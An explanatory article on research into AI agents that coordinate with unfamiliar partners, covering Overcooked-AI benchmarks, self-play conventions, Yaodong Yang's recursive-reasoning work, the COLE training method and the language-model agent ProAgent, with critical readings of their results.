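# Yaodong Yang's research on cooperative AI agents and human-AI coordination

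## Why is it hard for an AI agent to cooperate with a stranger?

Human-AI coordination research studies how an AI program (an "agent") can carry out a task jointly with a person. It grew largely out of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each guided by a numerical reward. Agents that learn together usually become good teammates for each other, but they have trouble working with a partner they did not train with.

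Yaodong Yang is an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university's staff page, *Yaodong Yang*, lists his fields as reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems. He took his doctorate at University College London and taught at King's College London before returning to China. He has since moved towards alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to a later Berggruen Institute biography, *Yaodong Yang*, his research centres on "human-AI safe interaction and value alignment".

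### Conventions that work for one pair only

Coordination is easiest to study in common-payoff games, where all players receive the same reward and so their interests never conflict. The obvious way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which it practises only with copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, so it might also produce good teammates.

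Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why success in competitive games doesn't carry over to cooperative ones. In a competitive game, an agent that plans against a perfect opponent loses nothing when the real opponent blunders. In their small example, the agent plans for 3 points and gets 7. When players share a payoff, a partner's blunder hurts both of them. In the cooperative version of the example, an agent that plans for 8 points gets 1.

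Agents can fail to cooperate with a stranger even when neither blunders. Suppose two players must each pull one of two levers without talking, and both score 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. If one pair trains by self-play and settles on lever 1, and another pair trains separately and settles on lever 2, a player from the first pair will score 0 with a player from the second.

| Shared score | Second agent of pair A (lever 1) | Second agent of pair B (lever 2) |
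|---|---|---|
| First agent of pair A (lever 1) | 1 | 0 |
| First agent of pair B (lever 2) | 0 | 1 |

Each original pair gets a perfect score, but both mixed pairs score zero. More practice wouldn't help, because each agent already gets the highest score possible in its training. It has learned a convention that doesn't work with a partner who learned a different one.

The game is a simpler version of one in Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practice or prior agreement. The paper's version has ten levers, so two strangers who pick at random match one time in ten. If one lever's payoff is lowered to 0.9, strangers should both pull it because it is the only one that stands out. Guessing among the nine better levers earns about 0.11 on average. Agents trained together through self-play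 avoid the 0.9 lever because they can always get the full point by settling on one of the others.

Something similar happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a partner's hints. The top score is 25. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint as "play your second card". Twenty people from a board-game club averaged 9.15 with a leading self-play agent, and 15.75 with one trained by other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose. (Other-play shuffles the labels, in Hanabi the colours, separately for each player during training, so a convention that hangs on an arbitrary label earns little.)

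### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a two-player cooking game modelled on the video game *Overcooked*, as a test that people can also play. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. At every step a player moves in one of four directions, stands still or interacts with whatever it is facing. The standard episode lasts 400 steps, about a minute of play.

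Most researchers use the same five kitchen layouts, and Yang's later language-model agent, *ProAgent* (2023), was also tested on them. The scores below come from *OvercookedV2* (2025), in which Gessler, Ellis and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play and then paired each with the others. The last column gives the swapped-partner score after a change to the training, explained below.

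| Layout | What it demands | Own partner | Swapped partners | Swapped, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Not colliding in a tight space | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Doing the job that one's own side of the kitchen favours | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Getting around a ring without blocking each other | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing everything across a counter | 199 | 138 | 193 |
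| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Forced Coordination is hard because a counter splits the kitchen, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other, so neither cook can deliver a soup alone. In other layouts, a competent agent can make up for poor teamwork by ignoring its partner and doing all the work itself, but in this one that approach scores zero.

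Gessler and colleagues argue that the drop from the third column to the fourth comes mostly from unfamiliar situations rather than the mismatched conventions seen in the lever game. An agent that has only played with itself has met only the situations its own habits produce. If a partner creates a new one, for example by leaving a dish on an odd counter, the agent may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. To test this, they collected situations from games between mismatched agents and started self-play episodes from them. No agent trained with a different partner, so no shared convention could form. In Forced Coordination, the gap between agents' scores with their own partners and with swapped partners fell from 61 points to 8.

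A gap of 71 remained in Coordination Ring, however. In that kitchen, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents stick to one direction of travel and collide with anyone coming the other way. So some of the lever problem may well exist in Overcooked, though less than the raw scores suggest.

(Carroll and colleagues had considered the unfamiliar-situations explanation back in 2019 and thought it unlikely, but they proposed a test: train one agent on arbitrary kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, later did something close to this. They trained agents with a single partner across a vast range of generated environments, and those agents beat competitive baselines when working with real people.)

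### A stand-in for people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many papers use a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing through a web page, threw out the very poor games, and kept between 12 and 17 for each kitchen. They divided the games into two sets and trained a separate model on each by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the model learns to predict a person's next action from the state of the kitchen. Agents can practise with one model during training, but are paired with the other, the proxy, only in the test.

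The proxy is a mediocre cook. It learned from only a dozen or so games, and it copies people's dawdling along with their good ideas. It also gets stuck repeating one action until a hand-written rule makes it move at random. Paired with itself, it plays roughly as well as an average person in the first three kitchens of the table and clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained their own proxy for *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) and found the same split. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore class the first proxy as a "middle-level" partner in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (2023), which introduced the COLE training method. The follow-up, *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), attributes the proxy's limits to the quality and quantity of the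 human data and therefore adds stronger partners to the test.

Unlike a person, the proxy also can't learn during a game. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to move. When Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with 60 people, an agent trained with a human model still beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens, but its advantage was weaker than with the proxy. They guess that this was because people adapted. If so, proxy scores exaggerate how badly a rigid agent would do with a real person.

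### Four standard training methods

The same four methods often serve as baselines in Overcooked papers, including the COLE and ProAgent papers. Two of them rely on a best response, the strategy that scores highest against a given partner or mixture of partners.

- Self-play (SP): the agent trains only with copies of itself.
- Population-based training (PBT): a pool of agents plays in pairs, and at intervals altered copies of the best members replace the worst.
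- Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), from Strouse and colleagues: the agent learns a best response to a frozen pool of self-play agents and their own half-trained earlier versions.
- Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), from Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*: pool members earn a bonus for varied behaviour, and a final agent then trains most often with the partners it does worst with.

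Population-based training is similar to self-play because its pool members all learn together, which in a common-payoff game pushes them towards one way of playing. Fictitious co-play avoids this by freezing the partners, so the agent has to do all the adapting. When Strouse and colleagues left out the half-trained partners, deliveries with the human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per episode.

MEP encourages variety by adding a reward bonus, which is larger for actions the pool seldom takes. For action a in state s, the bonus is −α log π̄(a | s), where α sets its size and π̄ is the pool's average policy (a policy gives the probability of each action in each state).

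### Agents that model each other

None of these four methods requires the agent to carry an explicit model of what its partner is thinking. Yang's early papers tried exactly that. (The name needs some care. The computer-science bibliography dblp has six researchers called Yaodong Yang, and dblp's entry *Yaodong Yang 0001* identifies the one at Peking University by his past at University College London and Huawei. The affiliations on the two papers below match.)

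Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a simplification that was common in the field. Call the agent's action a, its partner's action b and the current state s. Many methods treat the two choices as independent once the state is known:

π(a, b | s) = π₁(a | s) · π₂(b | s)

Their method, PR2, drops the assumption:

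π(a, b | s) = π₁(a | s) · π₂(b | s, a)

The only change is the a in the last term, which adds the "I think that you think" reasoning. This term describes how the partner would act if it took the agent's choice of a into account. The agent can't observe this, so it learns an approximation, ρ(b | s, a), which is proportional to exp(Q(s, a, b)). Q is the total reward the agent can expect from that combination of actions, so high-reward replies get most of the probability. The agent then rates each of its own actions by averaging over the likely replies.

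In one experiment with PR2, two agents share a reward and each pick a number between −10 and 10. The reward peaks at 0 when both pick −5 and at 10 when both pick 5, with a deep valley in between. Both agents start at 0, where the reward is about −4.4. If only one of them jumps to 5, the reward drops to about −11. Agents that treat their partner's current behaviour as fixed therefore have no reason to try 5, and both drift down to −5. A PR2 agent predicts that if it chose 5, a partner who took that into account would choose 5 as well, giving a reward of 10. PR2 reached this higher peak. The other methods ended with a reward of 0, except for one that occasionally reached the higher peak.

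But this works when both players reason the same way. When Wen and colleagues paired PR2 with four other learning methods, two of the pairings reached only the low peak and two failed completely. Their proof that PR2 converges covers self-play in games with a single equilibrium, meaning one combination of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The lever game has more than one. There, PR2's model would predict that the partner will pull lever 1 if the agent does, and lever 2 if the agent does. Both levers would look like perfect choices, so the agent still couldn't tell which one a stranger would pull.

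A second paper, *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019), which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2020, drops the assumption that all players reason to the same depth. A level-0 player acts without modelling anyone, and a level-k player makes the best response to a player at level k − 1. In a mixed version, the level-k player assumes that its partners' levels follow a Poisson distribution over all the lower levels.

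Wen and colleagues' main illustration is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to some fraction of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so if the fraction is one half, a level-1 player says 25, a level-2 player says about 13, and endless reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium. In the experiment, with ten agents and a fraction of 0.7, agents using the new method with three levels of reasoning reached 0.0. PR2 stopped at 9.8, and DDPG, a standard method that ignores the other players, at 30.2. Depth alone doesn't explain the difference, since the new method reached 0.3 with a single level, the same depth as PR2. And 0 is a good guess only if the other players reason that far too. Most people say between 13 and 25 in the one-half version, as Wen and colleagues point out, and an agent that always said 0 would usually lose to them.

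They tested the method with unfamiliar partners in a navigation task where two agents must cover two landmarks without colliding. It clearly outperformed the older methods, but every method in the comparison did better when paired with copies of itself than with the other methods.

Level-k reasoning appeals to researchers worried about conventions because its lowest level is a player who acts at random and so has no conventions to pass on. Hu and colleagues tried a version of it in Hanabi with little success. At five levels, their agents scored 7.22 with their own partners and 2.04 with strangers. Two years later, in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained all the levels at the same time. This simple change gave competitive scores with unfamiliar partners, including a bot built to play like a human.

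## How can an agent be trained for partners it has never met?

Fictitious co-play and MEP build a pool of partners and then train one final agent with it. In open-ended learning, each newly trained agent joins the pool, and the next agent trains with the enlarged pool. Yang worked on this idea for competitive games, and other researchers later applied it to cooperation.

### Diversity where no strategy always wins

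In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that many real games contain cycles like this. A learner that always trains to beat its current opponents can keep going round the cycle and relearning strategies it already has. Training against a more varied pool of opponents should prevent this, but that requires a definition of "varied".

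Their definition looks at results. Two strategies are similar if they win and lose against the same opponents. Put the payoffs in a table M, with a row for each strategy and a column for each opponent, and compute L = MMᵀ, which compares every row with every other. Then imagine drawing a random group from the pool under a rule that makes similar strategies unlikely to appear together. (The rule is a determinantal point process, which physicists devised for particles that repel each other. The chance of drawing a group is proportional to the determinant of its part of L.) The diversity of the pool S is the average size of the group:

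Diversity(S) = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹)

Here I is the identity matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose the opponent can play Rock, Paper or Scissors, and a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. A pool with only Rock has a diversity of 0.67. Adding a second copy of Rock raises it to 0.80, while adding Paper instead raises it to 1.25. A pool with Rock, Paper and Scissors has a diversity of 1.5.

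The new measure hardly rises when "98% Rock, 2% Scissors" is added to a pool that already contains "99% Rock, 1% Scissors". Counting the linearly independent rows of M would be simpler, but would treat the two as fully separate strategies. In training, each new strategy maximises the sum of its payoff against the opponent's current mixture and τ times the diversity of the enlarged pool, where τ sets the weight given to diversity.

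Perez Nieves and colleagues judge the result by exploitability, the total that players could gain by switching to their best replies. They tested their method on a table of results between 888 strategies for AlphaStar, a StarCraft program. It brought exploitability close to zero with fewer than 50 of those strategies, while older methods levelled off at higher values.

The mathematics also works for two-player games that aren't zero-sum, but the motive is competitive, since a gap in a player's repertoire matters most when an opponent wants to exploit it. Low exploitability doesn't help much with a stranger. Even the pair that settled on lever 1 in the lever game has an exploitability of zero, because neither player can gain by switching.

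### How COLE works

Yang Li, Shao Zhang, Jichen Sun, Yali Du, Ying Wen, Xinbing Wang and Wei Pan brought open-ended learning to cooperative games with Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE). Yaodong Yang did not co-write this work, but Ying Wen also co-wrote the diversity paper above and the earlier papers on recursive reasoning. Li and colleagues cite two other papers that Yaodong Yang co-wrote, both from 2021, as examples of open-ended learning in competitive games: *Diverse Auto-curriculum Is Critical for Successful Real-world Multiagent Learning Systems* and *Towards Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-Ended Learning in Zero-Sum Games*.

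Yang and his colleagues criticize earlier pool methods for pursuing a fixed goal, such as the average reward across the pool. The average can rise while new strategies still fail with particular partners, a problem they call cooperative incompatibility. They found it in a training run of MEP, where the mean reward kept rising, but after a while many strategies scored higher with older members of the pool than with new ones. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* gives an everyday example from a kitchen with two recipes. An FCP agent that has settled on onion soup does well with people who also cook onion soup, but ruins the plans of someone who prefers tomato.

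To detect the problem, COLE draws the pool as a graph. In the game graph, every strategy is a node, and the arrow from i to j carries w(i, j), the average score when i plays with j. The preference graph keeps one arrow per strategy, pointing to the partner with which it scores highest (copies of itself don't count). That is all "prefer" means here. Preference centrality then measures how few arrows reach a strategy. In its simplest form, for a pool of n strategies, it is

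η(i) = 1 − (number of arrows pointing to i) / (n − 1)

Low is good. At 0, every other strategy does best with i, and at 1 none does.

Here is an invented pool in which A, B and C are already present and D has just joined.

| Average score | with A | with B | with C | with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| B | 100 | – | 30 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 30 | – | 25 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 25 | – |

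C averaged 25 with the two strategies before it, and D averages 65 with the three before it, so by this measure the newcomers are getting much better. But A still does best with B, B with A, and C with B, so no arrow points to D, and its η is 1, the same as C's.

However, the measure ignores how narrowly a strategy misses being the best partner. If D scored 99 with A, 99 with B and 29 with C, it would be one point behind the best partner for each, but its η would still be 1. And if 100 is the game's maximum score, no new strategy can do better with A than B does. Li and colleagues accept that an η of 0 may be unreachable, so they require only that each new strategy rank among the k best in the pool.

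Each round starts with filling in the table of scores. A "solver" then decides how often the next strategy should train with each member of the pool, using the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a team's earnings. A member's Shapley value is the average change in the team's value when that member joins, taken over all possible orders of joining.

If a group's value is the sum of its pair scores, each strategy's Shapley value is half its total with the others: 105 for A and B, 97.5 for D and 37.5 for C. COLE converts these values into shares, subtracts each share from one and rescales the results to sum to one, so that the weakest contributor becomes the most frequent partner. In this simplified version, C would be the partner about 30% of the time, D about 24%, and A and B about 23% each.

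COLE's actual group value weights each pair's score by how unpopular the two strategies are, as measured by a version of PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages. Fifty strategies can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, so the solver samples orders at random. A bonus also favours partners that the trainer has seldom used.

The next strategy s then trains to maximise

J(s, φ) = E[w(s, p)] + α · w(s, s)

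where E is the average over partners p drawn with the solver's probabilities φ, and α sets the weight of self-play. In the version that Li and colleagues prefer, called 1:3, a quarter of the training data comes from self-play and three quarters from games with the pool. They also tried 0:4, with no self-play at all. That agent stood in the way of a PBT agent carrying a plate for about 11 seconds of a one-minute game.

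Li and colleagues prove that the process converges to a strategy that all others in the pool prefer, but the proof assumes that every training round produces a strategy ranked in the top k. In the 2024 journal version of *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, they call this assumption strict and say their program repeats any round that doesn't meet it. If k is small, training may fail to produce such a strategy, and if k is large, convergence may be very slow.

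The proof also seems to have a gap. It moves from the claim that the worst η among the top k keeps shrinking to the conclusion that it approaches zero. But a number can keep shrinking without approaching zero. For example, the product 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × ... always stays above 0.28. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In COLE's own training run, most strategies did prefer the newest ones.

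### Scores with trained partners and the human proxy

Li and colleagues tested COLE with two kinds of unfamiliar partner, the human proxy and "experts", which were agents they had trained themselves with the four standard methods. Each method's score with the experts is its average with the other methods' agents. The last column of the table comes from the journal paper's variant, which replaces the Shapley value with a weighted total of each strategy's scores.

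| Layout | Best baseline, experts | COLE, experts | COLE, human proxy | Simpler solver, human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 209.83 (PBT) | 212.80 | 146.0 | 133.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 179.83 (MEP) | 178.80 | 148.8 | 157.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 158.83 (PBT) | 166.32 | 128.8 | 98.4 |
| Forced Coordination | 70.33 (PBT) | 86.40 | 46.4 | 24.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 76.67 (MEP) | 105.84 | 82.0 | 57.6 |

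With expert partners, COLE leads by a clear margin in Counter Circuit and a fair one in Forced Coordination, while Asymmetric Advantages is nearly a tie. Li and colleagues also claim a significant advantage in Cramped Room, but the lead there is 3 points, and elsewhere they dismiss a 4-point difference as within the margin of error. Self-play during training clearly helps. Without it, COLE's score with experts drops to 46.40 in Forced Coordination and 118.08 in Coordination Ring, below the best baseline in both.

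COLE beat the baselines in all five kitchens when paired with the human proxy. In Asymmetric Advantages, this was partly because the baselines scored only about a third as much from the left side as from the right, while COLE did well from both.

It's harder to say which part of COLE explains its better results. MEP trained with a pool of five partners, as in the original MEP paper, while COLE's pool grows to 50, so COLE's advantage may come from training with more partners. The Shapley value looks useful in the table, but the results vary a lot between training runs. In Forced Coordination, it raises the average score from 24.4 to 46.4, but the standard errors are about 21 and 17 points.

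COLE also requires a lot of computation. Even with sampled orders, the solver is so slow that the program keeps at most 50 strategies, and beyond that it deletes one of the ten oldest at random. Training for a single kitchen takes one to two days on a machine with two graphics cards. COLE also handles only two players, because an arrow between two strategies can't represent a team of three.

### What 130 people thought

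For the journal paper, the COLE team recruited 148 people from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and kept 130 after removing incomplete or unusable questionnaires. Seventy of the 130 had never played *Overcooked*. Each person played ten one-minute games. In each of the five kitchens, they played one game with COLE and one with a baseline agent, in random order. The experimenters randomly assigned each person one baseline agent for all five kitchens. Participants could tell the two agents apart only by the colour of the chef's hat. They earned 50 yuan, plus 5 for each kitchen in which they reached a target score.

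After every game, participants rated the agent's teamwork, its contribution and how well they understood its intentions. COLE had the highest score and the highest ratings on all three questions in Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. In Cramped Room, all the methods except self-play did about equally well.

At the end, participants compared their two agents directly. In the results below, 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a strong preference for COLE.

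| COLE compared with | SP | PBT | FCP | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cooperates more fluently? | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Which did you prefer? | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Which did you understand better? | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

COLE comes out ahead in every comparison, though only modestly against MEP. Participants were divided among four baselines, so each column rests on roughly a quarter of them, and the paper gives no margins of error for these averages. The paper says the self-play figures mean that people thought COLE would do better with a probability of over 80%. That goes too far, because the figures are averages of how strongly people favored one agent over the other.

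MEP did slightly better than COLE in Coordination Ring because the MEP agent always went round the ring anticlockwise, so people quickly learned how to keep out of its way. COLE varied its route and got into more conflicts. The journal paper treats the high ratings for MEP as a misconception, on the grounds that a fixed habit isn't real cooperative skill. But the ratings had some basis, since understanding a teammate's intentions in a one-minute game mostly means predicting what they will do, and participants could predict what the MEP agent would do. The result also fits Carroll and colleagues' guess that people adapt to rigid agents.

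### Newer ways to find difficult partners

Three training methods from 2025 and 2026 take different approaches to the problem. None of their papers uses COLE as a baseline, so the results don't show whether the methods improve on it.

COLE gives more training time to partners that are hard to work with, but some partners are hard to work with because they are bad at the game. In the invented pool, C might be a capable cook with unusual habits or a hopeless one, and its scores with the others don't reveal which. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, separate the two cases by also looking at how the partner does with a copy of itself:

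regret = (partner's score with itself) − (partner's score with the learner)

If C scores 30 with itself and 25 with D, D's regret is only 5, and D has little to learn from C. If C instead scores 100 with itself and still 25 with D, the regret is 75, and D has much more to learn.

Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT, trains an adversary to find partners with high regret. An adversary that could shape a partner's behaviour directly might achieve high regret by producing one that cooperates with its own copies and sabotages everyone else. To prevent this, GOAT first trains a generative model on games between MEP agents and then freezes it, so the adversary can only choose among partners the model can imitate. When they trained the adversary to minimise the score instead, it kept choosing poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner.

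GOAT was tested with 40 people in two kitchens. In a complex one where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, it scored 38% higher than the previous best method, GAMMA, which samples partners from a similar model without an adversary. In the other kitchen, Counter Circuit, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the maximum.

An agent can also work out during the game what kind of partner it has. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort recorded play into clusters that represent types of partner, and train an agent, TALENTS, to adjust its actions to the type. In a new game, TALENTS predicts what each type would do next and gives more weight to the types whose predicted actions best match what the partner does. At every step it also moves a little weight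 back to all the types, so that it can revise its guess. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version that didn't move weight back kept its first guess, and its score fell.

In a harder version of Overcooked, with expiring orders and dishes that can burn, TALENTS achieved higher team scores with people than GAMMA or an ordinary best response to a pool, based on data from 119 participants. But in tests with other AI agents, it scored lowest of the three in Forced Coordination, with 28 against 41 for GAMMA and 70 for the best response. The researchers suspect that guessing a partner's style helps little in a kitchen where each player's job is fixed.

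In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create varied partners by penalizing them for coming near certain situations, so they have to find other ways to do the task. The main agent then trains under the normal rules, both with these partners and with copies of itself. The method gradually stops penalizing situations essential to the task, such as picking up a plate, because a partner that avoided them couldn't cook at all.

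The clearest result comes from a task in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. The goals can be divided among them in 24 ways, so separately trained teams easily settle on different assignments. Agents trained by FCP scored 987 with copies of themselves and 236 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained by state blocking scored 982 and 957. This task is easier than the lever game because agents can see where the others are heading before they commit to a goal. The unfamiliar partners in the state-blocking test also came from other state-blocking runs, so they too had practised with teammates who take unusual routes.

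## How does ProAgent work, and how well does it cooperate?

Unlike most of the agents described so far, ProAgent doesn't need new training for every kitchen, because it runs on a general-purpose language model, GPT-3.5, which gets the rules of the game in writing. Like PR2, Yaodong Yang's earlier method, ProAgent predicts what its partner will do next, but it gets its predictions from the language model as a line of text instead of learning them from rewards. Ceyao Zhang, Kaijie Yang and Siyi Hu were joint first authors of the ProAgent paper, and Yaodong Yang was the corresponding author.

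### One decision in Cramped Room

In one example from Cramped Room, adapted from the appendix of *ProAgent*, the only pot contains two onions and needs a third. ProAgent (Player 0) is holding an empty dish, and its teammate (Player 1) is holding an onion.

Ordinary code first turns the game state into sentences: Player 0 holds one dish, Player 1 holds one onion, the pot has two onions. The researchers also tried giving GPT-3.5 the kitchen as a grid of symbols, but it couldn't work out the distances between objects. The prompt therefore rules out single moves and tells the model to ignore positions, so the model decides what to do but not how to get there.

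The planner, which is the language model itself, next writes an analysis of the scene, then a guess at the teammate's intention, then a plan for ProAgent. The guess and the plan must come from a short list of skills, such as picking up an onion, filling a dish with soup or putting something on the counter. Here the model might write that the pot needs one more onion and that Player 1 has one, predict `put_onion_in_pot()` for Player 1, and select `fill_dish_with_soup()` for ProAgent.

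That plan is premature, and the "verificator" should catch it. ProAgent can fill a dish only if it is holding one and the soup is cooking or ready, and here the soup is neither. When a plan fails the check, ProAgent queries the language model again to go through the preconditions one by one, double-check the answer, and then state what went wrong. The double-check is useful because the model also makes mistakes when it reviews the preconditions. In one published example, it first judged that ProAgent's hand was empty when ProAgent was holding a dish, then corrected itself in the second round. The planner then receives the explanation of what went wrong and writes a new analysis, guess and plan.

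Suppose the new plan is to wait, which is on the published prompt's list of skills even though the prompt also says "You cannot wait". The controller, which turns each skill into moves on the grid, makes the agent move randomly. When the teammate adds the third onion, the soup starts cooking and `fill_dish_with_soup()` now passes the check. The controller finds a path to the pot using a search program that comes with Overcooked-AI, then has the agent face the pot and interact with it. The language model is not involved in this step.

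The memory module keeps the rules permanently, but it keeps only a limited number of recent scenes, analyses, guesses and skills, and eventually drops older ones. Belief correction edits the guesses. Suppose the teammate had put its onion down on the counter instead. ProAgent can replace the stored guess with what the teammate did, `place_obj_on_counter()`, so that later prompts contain an accurate record. Or it can keep the guess and mark it as wrong, so that the model can consider why. Both options change only the text the language model gets next, not the model itself.

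ProAgent's language model analyzes the scene, predicts its teammate's intention, chooses a skill and explains why plans failed. The researchers wrote the rules, the skills and their preconditions, the example scenes and the code that describes the kitchen. ProAgent needs no training, but someone has to write all of this again for a new game.

### Scores with trained agents

The researchers tested ProAgent in the five standard kitchens with agents trained by self-play, PBT, FCP, MEP and COLE, using the COLE team's published agents. The six methods, including ProAgent, make 36 ordered pairings, and each pairing played ten games. The averages below exclude the six pairings of a method with itself, so each score covers five kinds of partner.

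| Layout | ProAgent as Player 0 | Best other method | ProAgent as Player 1 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 197.3 ± 6.1 | 196.3 ± 16.8 (FCP) | 194.2 ± 10.5 | 196.0 ± 11.9 (FCP) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 228.7 ± 23.0 | 201.3 ± 34.5 (COLE) | 229.8 ± 21.9 | 184.0 ± 41.8 (MEP) |
| Coordination Ring | 175.3 ± 29.0 | 168.8 ± 26.1 (COLE) | 183.0 ± 31.7 | 159.3 ± 25.3 (MEP) |
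| Forced Coordination | 49.7 ± 33.1 | 44.7 ± 36.4 (FCP) | 31.0 ± 33.9 | 61.7 ± 46.0 (PBT) |
| Counter Circuit | 126.3 ± 32.3 | 95.5 ± 25.2 (COLE) | 128.5 ± 28.1 | 100.8 ± 31.1 (COLE) |

ProAgent scores highest on every layout as Player 0, though by only one point in Cramped Room. As Player 1, it scores highest on three layouts. The researchers acknowledge that it scores below PBT in Forced Coordination, but they don't mention that it also scores below COLE (57.3), MEP (39.3) and FCP (32.2), which puts it fifth out of six.

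It's unclear how reliable the leads are, because the researchers describe the ± figures as standard errors in one place and as standard deviations in another. If they are standard errors, even the 31-point lead over COLE in Counter Circuit could easily be chance. If they are standard deviations across all 50 games, that lead is unlikely to be chance, but the leads in Cramped Room and Forced Coordination still could be. The ranking of the trained agents isn't very stable either. COLE came last in Cramped Room in both positions, although it came first there in its own developers' test.

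The researchers attribute the trouble in Forced Coordination to conventions like those in the lever game. Two FCP agents pass onions over the first counter and dishes over the third, while two MEP agents pass everything over the first. ProAgent's planner couldn't adopt such a convention even if it detected one, because its skill for putting something down doesn't specify which counter to use.

### Scores with the human proxy

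When paired with the human proxy, ProAgent did best in four of the five kitchens and beat the previous best method by more than 10% on average. Its lead was especially large when it played as Player 0 in Forced Coordination. This result matters more than the others because a good cook in that kitchen can't make up for a weak partner.

The researchers put these results under the heading "Collaborating with Humans", but the main paper reports no trial with real people. They also conclude that ProAgent has a "preference" for rational teammates such as the proxy, and take this as a sign that it is trying to understand them. A higher score with one partner doesn't show that. The proxy is also an odd example of a rational teammate, because it tends to get stuck.

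### How much comes from reasoning about the teammate?

The researchers removed parts of the planner's reasoning and measured the score in Cramped Room:

| Planner writes | Score |
|---|---|
| Analysis, guess at the teammate's intention, plan | 204 |
| Analysis and plan | 184 |
| Plan only | 100 |

Writing an analysis raises the score far more than guessing the teammate's intention, which adds 20 points, or one soup. Cramped Room may understate the value of the guess, though, because self-play agents lost almost nothing there when they swapped partners, so there is little to gain from understanding the teammate. The same test in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit would have been more informative. The comparison also removes the guess entirely, so it doesn't show whether correcting wrong guesses helps.

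ProAgent relies heavily on its verificator. Without it, the success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%, though the researchers don't give the rate with it.

The controller may also explain part of ProAgent's lead. When a teammate blocks the way, its search program finds another route, and its random moves during a pause can get ProAgent out of a teammate's path. The researchers present both as examples of cooperative behaviour, but neither requires ProAgent to infer its teammate's intentions. The trained agents were known to follow rigid routes and get stuck in standoffs, and Counter Circuit, where ProAgent leads COLE by about 30 points in either position, has narrow passages that players easily block. The researchers didn't test the trained agents with the same navigation, or ProAgent without it, so it is unclear how much the controller contributes.

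### Later tests of ProAgent

In 2026, two groups used ProAgent as a baseline, and both got better results with agents of their own.

In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues replace written reasoning with simulated games. One language model predicts the partner's next move, and a second predicts how the kitchen will change and what reward will follow. For each possible move, their agent simulates ten games to the end, choosing its own later moves at random. It then picks the move whose best simulated game scores highest. In the five standard kitchens, it generally beat ProAgent, both with the human proxy and with other agents. However, the method requires a lot of computation. In a 400-step game with six possible moves, following the published procedure literally takes 48,000 calls to a language model for the first move alone.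 The predictions aren't especially good either, with the model of the partner right between 50% and 62% of the time.

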